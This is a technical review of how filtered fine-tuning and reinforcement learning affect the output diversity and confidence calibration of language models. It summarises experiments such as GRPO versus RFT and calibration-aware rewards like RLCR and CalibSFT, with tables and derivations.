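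Combining the two kinds of example in the right proportions seems more promising. Tang and colleagues got their best results on one model by giving successes half the weight of failures. Zhu and colleagues also got better overall results than PPO and GRPO by giving failures more weight. These tests all used mathematics problems, but *EAPO* (2026) found the same effects on entropy in open-ended question answering, which is closer to alignment data.

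### Correct answers that were already likely

RL can favour common answers even when the verifier accepts all the correct ones. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains this with a simplified model of RL. In this model, RL samples answers from the generator once, gives each correct answer in the sample a reward of 1, and gives every other answer 0, including correct answers that were not sampled. It then finds the optimal policy under a KL penalty.

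They identify two biases. Selection bias means that correct answers with higher probability are more likely to be sampled and rewarded. Reinforcement bias means that an answer's gain in probability is proportional to its original probability, which leaves the ratio between common and rare answers unchanged. In this model, the narrowing therefore comes from selection bias.

For example, suppose a question has two correct answers, with probabilities of 20% and 1%. A sample of 16 answers contains the common one 97% of the time and the rare one 15% of the time. The rare answer starts with 4.8% of the total probability of correct answers. After RL with a small penalty, the rare answer's share averages about 1.2%, not counting samples with no correct answer.

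Filtered fine-tuning would keep the average at 4.8%. It also misses the rare answer in 85% of samples, but when the answer appears, it makes up a large share of the few answers kept. In the RL model, a rare answer that appears in the sample only returns to its original proportion. Real RL draws new samples throughout training, which gives a rare answer more chances to appear but also lets early losses carry over into later samples.

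Their remedy, differential smoothing, gives a larger reward to correct answers that the generator was unlikely to write. It adds −γ · log p(y) to the reward of each correct answer, where γ sets the strength. If every correct answer receives its reward, this term raises their original probabilities to the power 1 − γ/β before rescaling. The typicality bias described earlier has the opposite effect, with a power of 1 + α/β. Two correct answers in proportions of 80 to 20 would end up at 67 to 33 if γ were half of β, and would be equally common if γ equaled β.

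Applying the bonus only to correct answers is important. Gai and colleagues found that a bonus for all unlikely answers helped on Countdown, a number puzzle with many solutions, but hurt on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems with fewer. Rewarding likely answers had the opposite effects. Differential smoothing improved both single-attempt accuracy and the chance of success over many attempts on every data set and model they tested, with gains over GRPO of up to 6.7%. A correct but unusual answer would still get no bonus if the verifier rejected it.

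## Which method keeps more diversity in practice?

In theory, fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers should preserve more of their variety than RL does. Experiments support this in some settings and contradict it in others. Much depends on who wrote the training answers, how many answers per prompt the filter keeps, and how long training lasts. Using a different diversity measure can also reverse the result.

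### Measuring diversity

Researchers usually sample several answers to each prompt and compare them. The common measures respond to different things:

| Measure | How it works | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Averages −Σ p · log p over the model's next-token probabilities at each position | Treats a choice between synonyms, or plain nonsense, as diversity |
| Unique answers, answer entropy | Count the different final answers to a prompt, or measure how evenly the samples are spread over them | Ignore different routes to the same answer |
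| Distinct-n | Divides the number of different n-word sequences by the number of all such sequences | Responds to wording more than meaning, and tends to fall as texts get longer |
| Embedding distance | Converts each answer to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the distance between pairs | Can be small for opposite views on the same topic |
| Contradiction score | Uses a classifier to find pairs of answers that contradict or imply each other | Cannot separate a range of defensible views from incoherence |
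| Vendi score | Turns the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers | Depends on how good the similarity measure is |

These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the open model Olmo 3 through its training. On story-writing prompts, one version's wording became more varied, with its score for distinct word sequences rising from 0.23 to 0.80. But its stories became more alike, with the embedding distance between them falling from 0.54 to 0.20.

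Errors complicate every measure in the table. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem can differ in many ways, so a model that makes fewer mistakes will look less varied even if it still uses every correct method. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by comparing only correct answers, but for alignment data there is often no way to tell which answers are correct.

Many papers on RL report pass@k and treat a high value at large k as a sign that the model has kept its variety. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026) point out in *What pass@k Cannot Measure* that, for a given k, this depends only on p. If two models each solve a problem half the time, both have a pass@8 of 99.6%, even if one writes the same correct solution whenever it succeeds and the other chooses among ten.

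Across many problems, a fall in pass@k at large k does reveal one kind of narrowing, where the model can no longer solve some of the problems. For example, a model that solves every problem half the time has a pass@1 of 50% and a pass@8 of 99.6%, while a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both. GRPO caused this kind of narrowing in the Lean experiment. However, pass@k can stay steady even if the model no longer has several ways to solve each problem.

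### RFT and GRPO on the same problems

Rath and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two methods. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on 1,500 school word problems from GSM8K, choosing problems that the model got right in some of eight attempts but not all. Both methods sampled eight answers to each problem and went through the problems once. GRPO learned from all eight answers, with no KL penalty. RFT trained only on the shortest correct answer, and a second version of RFT added a KL penalty. They ran each method with three random seeds.

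| | RFT | RFT with KL penalty | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in token entropy | +0.028 | +0.032 | −0.055 |
| Change in answer entropy | +0.091 | +0.082 | −0.164 |
| Change in unique answers per problem | +0.56 | +0.52 | −1.30 |
| Distinct-3 among correct answers | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.436 |
| Pass@1 | 57.1% | 57.4% | 63.4% |
| Pass@8 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Pass@32 | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.9% |

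Every RFT run raised the first three measures and every GRPO run lowered them, yet pass@8 and pass@32 were almost the same for both.

Higher accuracy can explain most of the fall in unique answers. Each problem has one correct answer, so every other unique answer is wrong. GRPO raised pass@1 by about 5 percentage points over the starting model, or about 1.6 fewer wrong answers in 32 attempts. Roughly three quarters of the wrong answers to a problem differed from each other, so better accuracy alone would remove about 1.2 unique answers, close to the measured 1.3. When Rath and colleagues compared equal numbers of wrong answers, GRPO's were only 2 to 3% less varied than RFT's.

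The correct answers are better evidence. Their distinct-3 score was about 15% lower under GRPO than under RFT. RFT's solutions were shorter, which could have inflated its score, but the gap was still 14% after the researchers cut all solutions to the same length. This result rests on two runs per method because a software error overwrote the data from one seed. The score also measures wording, and two solutions that share few phrases may still do the same arithmetic in the same order.

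RFT's pass@1 ended 1 to 2 points below the starting model's. On a harder set of competition problems, RFT scored about 3 points below the starting model with one, two or four attempts, while GRPO was not clearly better or worse than the starting model. A developer could have kept the starting model's variety and its slightly higher accuracy by leaving it untrained.

The rule of keeping the shortest correct answer may explain both of RFT's results. A model's shortest correct solution is often unusual for that model, so training on it could raise entropy by adding a terse style to the ordinary one. Terse solutions also skip steps, which could cause mistakes. Favoring short answers does not raise diversity under every method, however, since in single runs GRPO with a length penalty lowered diversity about as much as GRPO without one. Running RFT on a randomly chosen correct answer, or on all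 of them, would help test this explanation, but that comparison is missing.

The result may also not hold for larger models. Rath and colleagues cite another 2026 experiment in which GRPO raised token entropy in two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters that had already learned to reason by training on another model's answers. Because RFT and GRPO differ in several ways, including whether failures affect the model, the comparison between them can't show which difference mattered.

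### Longer training

With larger models and much more training, entropy fell faster when the training data left out failed answers than when it included them. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied RAFT, a form of RFT that draws new answers from the current model at every iteration and trains on the correct ones. Each iteration used four answers to each of 1,024 mathematics problems. They also built RAFT++, which gives more weight to answers that have become more probable since they were sampled and limits how far any one answer can move the model.

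The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Learns from wrong answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | No | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | No | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| REINFORCE | Yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| PPO | Yes | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models while training only on correct answers. It learned faster at first, but its progress slowed after about 100 iterations and GRPO overtook it. By then, its token entropy had fallen much faster than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a lack of exploration. Once a model's samples nearly all follow the same approach, the filter has little new to keep. In support of this, allowing larger increases in probability kept RAFT++'s entropy steadier on the Llama model and improved its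 later results.

The entropy measurements are for RAFT++, not plain RAFT. They also cover both right and wrong answers, so part of the early fall may reflect faster learning. Still, they are consistent with the finding by Zhu, Xia and colleagues that training only on successes reduces entropy quickly when the model keeps resampling.

This result may differ from Rath and colleagues' mostly because the models received different amounts of training. Their RFT runs used at most 1,500 answers, one per problem. RAFT++ could use up to 4,096 answers per iteration and ran for hundreds of iterations.

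With enough resampling, filtering and RL may produce the same result. Bu, Huang and colleagues prove this in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) for a simplified model in which reasoning is a path through a tree of steps, some common and some rare. For example, comparing digits from left to right is a common step, and it correctly shows that 3.9 is greater than 3.11. It fails when comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0, where the model has to take the rarer step of adding first.

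In this simplified model, the common path is right on more questions, so it earns more reward on average, and training shifts probability to it from the rare paths. Without a KL penalty, enough training with REINFORCE, RAFT, PPO or GRPO pushes the rare paths' probability towards zero. The trained model then fails the questions that only a rare path can solve. Adding a KL penalty or leaving out easy questions helps preserve the rare paths. Bu and colleagues caution that their proof leaves out many complications of large language models.

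### Prompts with no correct answer

Xiong and colleagues found that much of GRPO's advantage over REINFORCE came from ignoring prompts on which all four sampled answers were wrong. Their version of REINFORCE gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so it made all four answers to such a prompt less likely. Filtered fine-tuning also ignores these prompts.

When the researchers removed these prompts from REINFORCE, its training reward rose considerably. Removing only the prompts that the model always got right did not help much. Removing both kinds kept entropy steadier and gave average accuracies of 56.4% and 28.5% on the two models, about the same as GRPO's.

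This matters for valid answers that a verifier cannot recognise. If the verifier rejects every valid answer to a question, REINFORCE with a reward of −1 would train the model away from all of them. With GRPO or filtered fine-tuning, the model would only fail to learn from that question.

However, a model's answers to a question can become less varied even if that question never produced a reward. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers a model gave during RL and compared this with the count from an equal number of base model samples. The model in training gave fewer different answers, even on questions it had not yet answered correctly. The narrowing must therefore have carried over from other questions. If the same happens with alignment data, training on questions with clear answers could narrow a model's responses to contested questions. The study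 covered only questions with checkable answers and did not test whether filtered fine-tuning has the same effect.

### Comparisons that use a reward model

The best-known early evidence that RL reduces diversity comes from a task without a verifier. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. They first fine-tuned it on reference summaries, then applied PPO with a reward model built from human preferences. To measure diversity, they sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts.

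PPO greatly reduced variety among summaries of the same post, as measured by distinct word sequences and embedding distance. It reduced variety among summaries of different posts much less. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully in either case.

Surprisingly, a stronger KL penalty made PPO's summaries of the same post less varied and lower in quality. In the Lean experiment, however, a strong penalty preserved rare proofs. Because the results differ, raising the penalty may not protect diversity on a new task.

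Kirk and colleagues also applied best-of-16 to the supervised model, sampling 16 summaries of each post and keeping the one the reward model scored highest. Across different posts, these summaries were at least as varied as the supervised model's unfiltered ones on the two measures that fell under PPO. The reward model's scores alone therefore cannot explain why PPO reduced variety across posts.

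That is mildly encouraging for filtering, but it is weak evidence about training on filtered answers, because best-of-16 chose summaries when the model was used and nobody fine-tuned a model on them. Variety across posts could also stay high even if selection left only one acceptable summary of each post, because the posts themselves differ. The heavy losses of variety that best-of-n can cause are among answers to the same prompt.

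*Back to Basics* (2024), which is closer to alignment training, used a reward model and a data set about helpful and harmless behaviour to compare RAFT with several RL methods. RAFT and simple forms of RL scored about the same on distinct words. Methods that achieved a higher reward tended to score slightly lower on distinct pairs of words. So the amount of optimisation may affect diversity of wording more than the choice between filtering and RL does. But counts of distinct words are a poor guide to hedging or to the range of opinions.

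*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) tested later models, including some from the Llama and Qwen families, and found that RL from human feedback still reduced diversity in most settings.

### Olmo 3 and the source of the answers

Karouzos and colleagues report results for Olmo 3 that seem to contradict the theory. They compared three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Think and Instruct used supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RL, while RL-Zero applied RL directly to the base model. They sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured the embedding distance between final answers, leaving out the chains of thought. The table gives each stage's average effect as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

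| Training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | RL | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the loss in diversity, and RL caused very little. But none of this supervised training was RFT on the model's own answers. Think's supervised data was about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Instruct's came from a broader set of sources, including several of OpenAI's GPT models.

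Supervised training minimises the forward KL divergence, which preserves the variety in the training data but not any variety missing from it. In RFT, the model generates its own training data, so the data keep the model's variety except for what sampling and the filter remove. Think's data started with answers from two other models, which covered a much narrower range than the base model's answers.

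The 38% loss doesn't isolate the effect of broader data, because Instruct's supervised training started from the Think model, which had already lost 62%. That training recovered about 40% of the loss. A model trained on the broader data directly from the base might have ended up with more diversity or less. Reasoning before answering did not directly cause the Think models' loss of diversity. When the researchers made these models answer without a chain of thought, accuracy fell sharply on hard tasks and diversity did not return.

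The 93% for RL-Zero also calls for caution, because the method preserved diversity partly by changing the model little. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models answered 50 to 61% of problems correctly, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. Their stories were no better than the base model's, while Think's and Instruct's beat the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons.

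RL could also remove a lot of diversity when there was more to remove. In the Instruct models, it removed 37% of the base model's diversity on GSM8K, where a verifier rewarded the final answer. The loss also depended on the reward. RL-Zero models kept 99% of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following formatting instructions, but 88% when rewarded for code that passed tests.

One comparison holds accuracy nearly fixed. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and a Think model without its chain of thought both scored about 49%. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and taking the most common of 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 for the Think model. This favours RL over training on answers from two other models, although the Think model was not trained to answer without its chain of thought.

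### Contested questions

Think lost the most diversity on PRISM (78%), a set of conversations that includes contested and value-laden topics, and on TruthfulQA (79%), a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Karouzos and colleagues blame the two-teacher data, which they think could not represent the range of perspectives these questions call for.

Although the embeddings of Think's answers to PRISM prompts had moved close together, the contradiction score showed that the answers still contradicted each other more often than they agreed. Instruct's answers had become more alike on both measures. Think's answers may still have expressed several views in similar language, or they may just have been inconsistent. The researchers could not tell which, and they note that their measures do not identify whose perspectives disappeared.

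On TruthfulQA, narrowing also made errors harder to correct. Taking the most common of 16 answers lowered accuracy for every model, because the most common answer tended to be the misconception.

### Fewer errors or fewer ideas?

Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity fell among all answers and among correct answers only, to separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. If diversity fell by 0.10 among all answers and by 0.06 among correct ones, they would count 60% of the loss as real narrowing and the rest as the removal of errors. By this measure, real narrowing made up 83% of the loss on a test of following precise instructions, 57 to 64% on mathematics, 38% on one set of programming tasks and less than 10% on another.

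The same training can therefore look harmless on a programming benchmark but remove many valid answers elsewhere. The method needs a verifier, so the researchers could not apply it to PRISM, where valid answers are most likely to conflict.

Training can make a model's valid answers more alike and still give users more distinct valid answers to choose from. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, had models write programs for 108 open-ended tasks. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned a result, and treated two programs as the same if they gave the same outputs. Valid programs from models trained with DPO or RL were more alike than those from base models or models with only supervised training. But the DPO and RL models produced valid programs so much more often that the same number of samples contained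 more distinct valid programs.

One model might write 20 valid programs in 100 attempts, all different, while another writes 80 valid ones of 40 different kinds. Someone who wants ideas for programs would prefer the second model. Someone worried about a minority opinion would want to know what share of the valid answers expressed it before and after training, and that share could fall steeply even if the number of different valid answers rose. Shypula and colleagues also compared published models from different developers, so differences in training data may account for some of their results.

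### Keeping one answer or several

RFT can severely narrow a model's output even when the model writes its own candidates. In *MusaCoder*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained models to write GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. After supervised fine-tuning, they sampled several programs for each task and discarded any that failed to compile, gave wrong numbers or relied on forbidden library functions. In early experiments, they kept only the best remaining program for each task. Fine-tuning on these programs cut the model's entropy to about a tenth of its earlier level.

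That was a problem for the next stage, RL, which needs varied attempts to learn from. Cheng and colleagues changed the filter to group correct programs by structure, such as how they divide the work and use memory, and to keep 4 to 8 programs per task from different groups. Each time a task came up, training used one of these programs, chosen at random.

With this version of RFT, the larger model solved 84.8% of benchmark tasks at least once in eight attempts, up from 82.6% without RFT, and its average success rate per attempt rose from 75.1% to 79.4%. RFT evidently still improved accuracy when the filter kept several solutions. The comparison leaves out the version that kept only the best program, and it measures success and speed rather than entropy, so it does not show how much of the lost variety the new filter recovered.

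Rath and colleagues also kept a single answer per problem, yet entropy rose slightly in their experiment. The selection criteria may explain the difference. The fastest programs for many tasks probably use the same few tricks, so the training data would repeat one template, while the shortest solutions to school problems need not share one. The learning rate may also have contributed, since it was ten times as high in Cheng and colleagues' supervised training.

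For GPU code in Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA used the common-sense rule of choosing the fastest program. A developer could apply this rule within each group of similar programs, which would still favour speed but keep more than one design. For advice or explanations, embedding distance may not be good enough for forming the groups if it puts opposing views close together.

### Conditions that favour each method

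Filtered fine-tuning is most likely to keep variety when the candidate answers come from the model being trained, the filter passes several different answers per prompt, and the developer stops after a round or two. These conditions suit a model that already performs well and mainly needs its worst answers removed, but a weak model may need many rounds to improve.

If the only good answers come from one or two stronger models, RL on the model's own answers will probably preserve more of its variety, but it may improve the model far less. A developer who needs the stronger models' abilities could collect answers from more of them, as Karouzos and colleagues recommend. They doubt that this would be enough by itself, since Think and Instruct ended with similar diversity despite their different data.

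RL also keeps more diversity when a verifier accepts valid answers in every form and the model has a lot to learn. Failures then help keep the model exploring, and the developer can limit the loss of diversity with a KL penalty or a bonus for rare correct answers. The developer should measure variety among correct answers during training, because accuracy and pass@k would not show that the model had settled on one solution per problem.

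Much alignment data has no such verifier, and the available reward models and judges may penalize valid answers for their style or viewpoint. For such data, the safer choice is probably one round of filtered fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with a threshold that lets several answers per prompt through. The filter's bias would then affect training only once.

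## Which method leaves the model better calibrated?

Supervised training can calibrate a model much better than ordinary RL does, but only if the data show where the model tends to be wrong. A filter that keeps only right answers removes much of that information. The best results so far come from methods that score confidence directly, in RL or in supervised training.

### Measuring calibration

A language model has two kinds of confidence, which can differ considerably. One is the probability it assigns to its answer, which a developer can read from the model's outputs or estimate by sampling. The other is the confidence it states in words or numbers, such as "80% sure". Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that RL from human feedback generally worsened the calibration of Llama-70B's probabilities. But for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was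 typically better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated samples.

The usual measure for either kind is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers group answers by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 0.20 |
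| 50% | 40 | 18 | 45% | 0.05 |

Here the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. Of the 100 answers, 60 are right, so a model that always gave 60% confidence would have an ECE of zero, though its confidence would be useless for spotting errors. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

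ECE can also fall when a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, if a model gives every answer 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate.

### Why right answers can teach overconfidence

Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 90% on each of 100 questions, but that choice is right on only 60. On the other 40, suppose the right answer gets the remaining 10%. If the developer samples one answer per question and keeps only the right ones, the data will contain on average 54 answers that match the model's first choice and 4 that don't. The first choice is right in 93% of this data, so training on it would tend to raise the model's confidence, which should instead fall to 60%.

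Training on reference answers to all 100 questions would lower the model's confidence, because 40 of them would differ from its first choice. Sampling 16 answers per question and keeping one right answer where there is one would have a similar effect, with 60 agreements and about 33 differences. Much of the harm therefore comes from dropping the hard prompts.

The higher confidence may be justified on the training questions, because the model has learned the right answers. The problem arises if it becomes equally sure of its answers to new questions, where its accuracy has not risen as much.

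Filtering for correctness also raises stated confidence, for the same reason that it removes hedged answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, average stated confidence rises by its variance divided by its mean. If half of the answers have a stated confidence of 90% and the other half 50%, a perfect verifier raises the average from 70% to 76%.

### Why a right-or-wrong reward does too

In ordinary RL with a verifier, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. If a model has a 20% chance of guessing correctly, guessing earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model knew, and stated confidence doesn't affect the reward.

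Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The part of its calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, even though it became more accurate.

They argue that, without an entropy bonus, the model with the highest reward must put all its probability on a single answer, but any mixture of right answers would earn as much. Either way, the model puts all its probability on right answers to the training questions, and the reward doesn't make it less confident on unfamiliar ones.

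### The closest comparison

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, come closest to comparing how filtered fine-tuning and RL affect calibration. They trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same seven tasks. For supervised training on school mathematics and trivia, they used the model's own answers and kept only the correct ones. For four classification tasks, they used reference labels.

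| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised fine-tuning left the model clearly better calibrated, but the comparison did not test filtering alone. On the mathematics and trivia tasks, confidence was the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. The training data included examples of this question for both right and wrong answers, so the model was trained to recognise errors that a filter would have removed.

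The experiment is better evidence about how the two objectives treat uncertainty. Suppose answers of a certain kind are right 70% of the time. Supervised training on yes-or-no labels for these answers teaches the model to say "Yes" with 70% probability. Under a right-or-wrong reward, "Yes" earns 0.7 on average and "No" earns 0.3, so the model does best by always saying "Yes". If the answers were right less than 50% of the time, it would do best by always saying "No".

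The trivia results show this jump. Xie and colleagues sorted the GRPO model's answers into ten groups by confidence. Average confidence rose from 1% in one group to 96% in the next, while accuracy rose from 44% to 67%. Between the corresponding groups for the supervised model, confidence rose from 46% to 64% and accuracy from 44% to 64%.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast in three Qwen3 models. On common-sense multiple-choice questions, supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.06 to 0.09 and GRPO gave 0.15 to 0.24, although GRPO was 2 to 5 percentage points more accurate. Again, the supervised data were reference labels, not filtered answers, and the supervised models answered without reasoning first.

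That last difference matters a lot because the probability of the final choice mostly reflects the conclusion already reached in the reasoning. When the untrained models reasoned before answering, they gave their final choice a probability above 99% in at least 94% of samples. When Yaldiz and colleagues replaced that reasoning with reasoning from another question that led to a different choice, the models switched to that choice at least 92% of the time, still with near certainty. Fine-tuning on filtered chains of thought would probably not fix this problem.

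There is direct evidence that RL with a right-or-wrong reward leaves models overconfident. The claim that training only on answers kept by a filter also causes overconfidence is inferred from the make-up of the data, since neither experiment compared the calibration of a model trained this way with that of an RL model.

### Reward models that prefer confidence

A reward model can add its own bias. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a standard test of reward models and added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). Given two copies of the same answer, the reward models consistently preferred the one with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. They also chose the worse of two answers much more often when it had a high confidence score and the better one had a low score.

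This bias would affect a filter as well as RL. If 10% of equally good candidates claim near certainty, best-of-16 selection could raise that share to 81% of the selected responses.

Leng and colleagues also compared published models before and after preference training, one trained with PPO and another with DPO. On the common-sense questions, the models gave a range of confidence scores before this training, but mostly scores near the top of the scale after it.

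The effect of PPO on calibration error (ECE) is less clear than the paper suggests. In its tests on Llama3-8B, PPO lowered the error in 9 of 12 cases. On school mathematics with reasoning, for instance, ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26 while accuracy rose from 55% to 74%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, so its confidence rose from about 98.5% to 99.6%. In that case, ECE fell because the model gave more correct answers, not because it became less confident.

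Leng and colleagues tried two corrections. PPO-M fine-tunes the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

r = r̂ + w · (r̂ − r̄) · (s − 0.5)

where r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and w is 2. High confidence raises the reward of an above-average answer and lowers that of a below-average one.

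On the common-sense questions, Llama3-8B had an ECE of 0.173 after ordinary PPO, 0.121 after PPO-M and 0.046 after PPO-C, with accuracy between 76% and 77% in each case. Scores on a test of general conversation barely changed. But the corrected models' confidence was little or no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. AUROC was 0.56 for PPO-M and 0.58 for PPO-C, compared with 0.58 for ordinary PPO, so most of the gain came from lower confidence overall. The PPO-C formula is also linear in s, so the highest reward always comes from stating a confidence of 0 or 10, never an intermediate value.

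### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve that problem with a quadratic penalty called the Brier score. In their method, RLCR, the model gives an answer and a confidence c, and its reward is

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

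Only the first term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence and 0.40 if it states 100%.

The reward also doesn't favor a worse answer just because its failure is easier to predict. When the stated confidence matches the answer's probability p of being right, the average reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

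Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answers would often be uncertain.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, six other data sets | ECE, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary RL | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
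| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Ordinary RL lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA only because accuracy rose. The trained model's AUROC there was 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other data sets, where accuracy hardly changed, its calibration got worse. RLCR improved calibration on both HotpotQA and the other data sets, though an ECE of 0.21 is still large.

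Asking the ordinary RL model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only to 0.34. The RLCR model reached 0.09 even without this step, so its reward accounts for most of the improvement.

It is unclear whether RLCR reduces accuracy on harder problems. Ma and colleagues found it 4.3 percentage points less accurate than their own method across five mathematics benchmarks, while their method matched ordinary GRPO. Their method rewards the reasoning and the confidence separately so that the two rewards don't conflict. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the same base model, RLCR was slightly more accurate than ordinary RL on mathematics (65.3% versus 64.2%).

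### Which scoring rules work?

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared many rewards of this type in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. When they used the Brier penalty alone, with no reward for correct answers, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four data sets used with Qwen2.5-3B. A wrong answer given with zero confidence receives no penalty, so the model can be perfectly calibrated even if all its answers are wrong.

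A milder version of this happens if the penalty is too heavy. Doubling the Brier term in RLCR changes the average reward for an honest answer to p(2p − 1), which is negative when p, the chance of being correct, is below one half. The model then does better by giving up on questions it would probably get wrong. On a version of HotpotQA, this cut accuracy on the hardest questions from 21.0% to 9.6%, compared with 20.3% for the ordinary RLCR reward. It destroyed accuracy on one mathematics data set and made little difference on another.

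Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that all make honest confidence optimal but penalise overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Models trained with a heavier penalty on overconfidence were generally less overconfident, and the correctness-only reward produced the most overconfident models. One of the most cautious rewards lowered accuracy on the easier problems in a mathematics data set from 53% to 33%, even though in theory it gives a model no incentive to fail deliberately.

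### Could a filter score calibration?

A single answer cannot show whether a model is calibrated. If a model assigns 70% confidence to an answer that turns out to be wrong, 70% may still have been the right estimate.

Using the Brier score as a best-of-n filter would reward overconfidence. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, and states its confidence sometimes as 70% and sometimes as 100%. A correct answer stated at 100% has no penalty, so it beats every answer stated at 70%. In RL, the wrong answers stated at 100% would count against overconfidence, but the filter discards them.

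Accepting each answer with a probability of one minus its penalty would avoid this. The filter would accept 79% of the honest answers, which state 70% confidence, and 70% of those that claim certainty. But about a fifth of the accepted honest answers would be wrong, and the developer would not want the model to imitate them.

A group of answers to the same question gives more information than a single answer, because the model's success rate across the group estimates the confidence it should have stated. If the true success rate is 50%, that estimate is typically off by about 18 percentage points with 8 answers and 7 points with 50.

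Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, uses groups of 50 answers. They replace the confidence in each answer with the average of the group's success rate and that answer's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 60% of the group is right, right answers get a confidence of 80% and wrong ones 30%, which averages out to 60% across the group. Discarding the wrong answers would raise that average to 80%, so they keep them. They train the model to state the new confidence on every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only in the right ones.

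| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Ordinary RL | 64.2% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT | 58.5% | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.18 |

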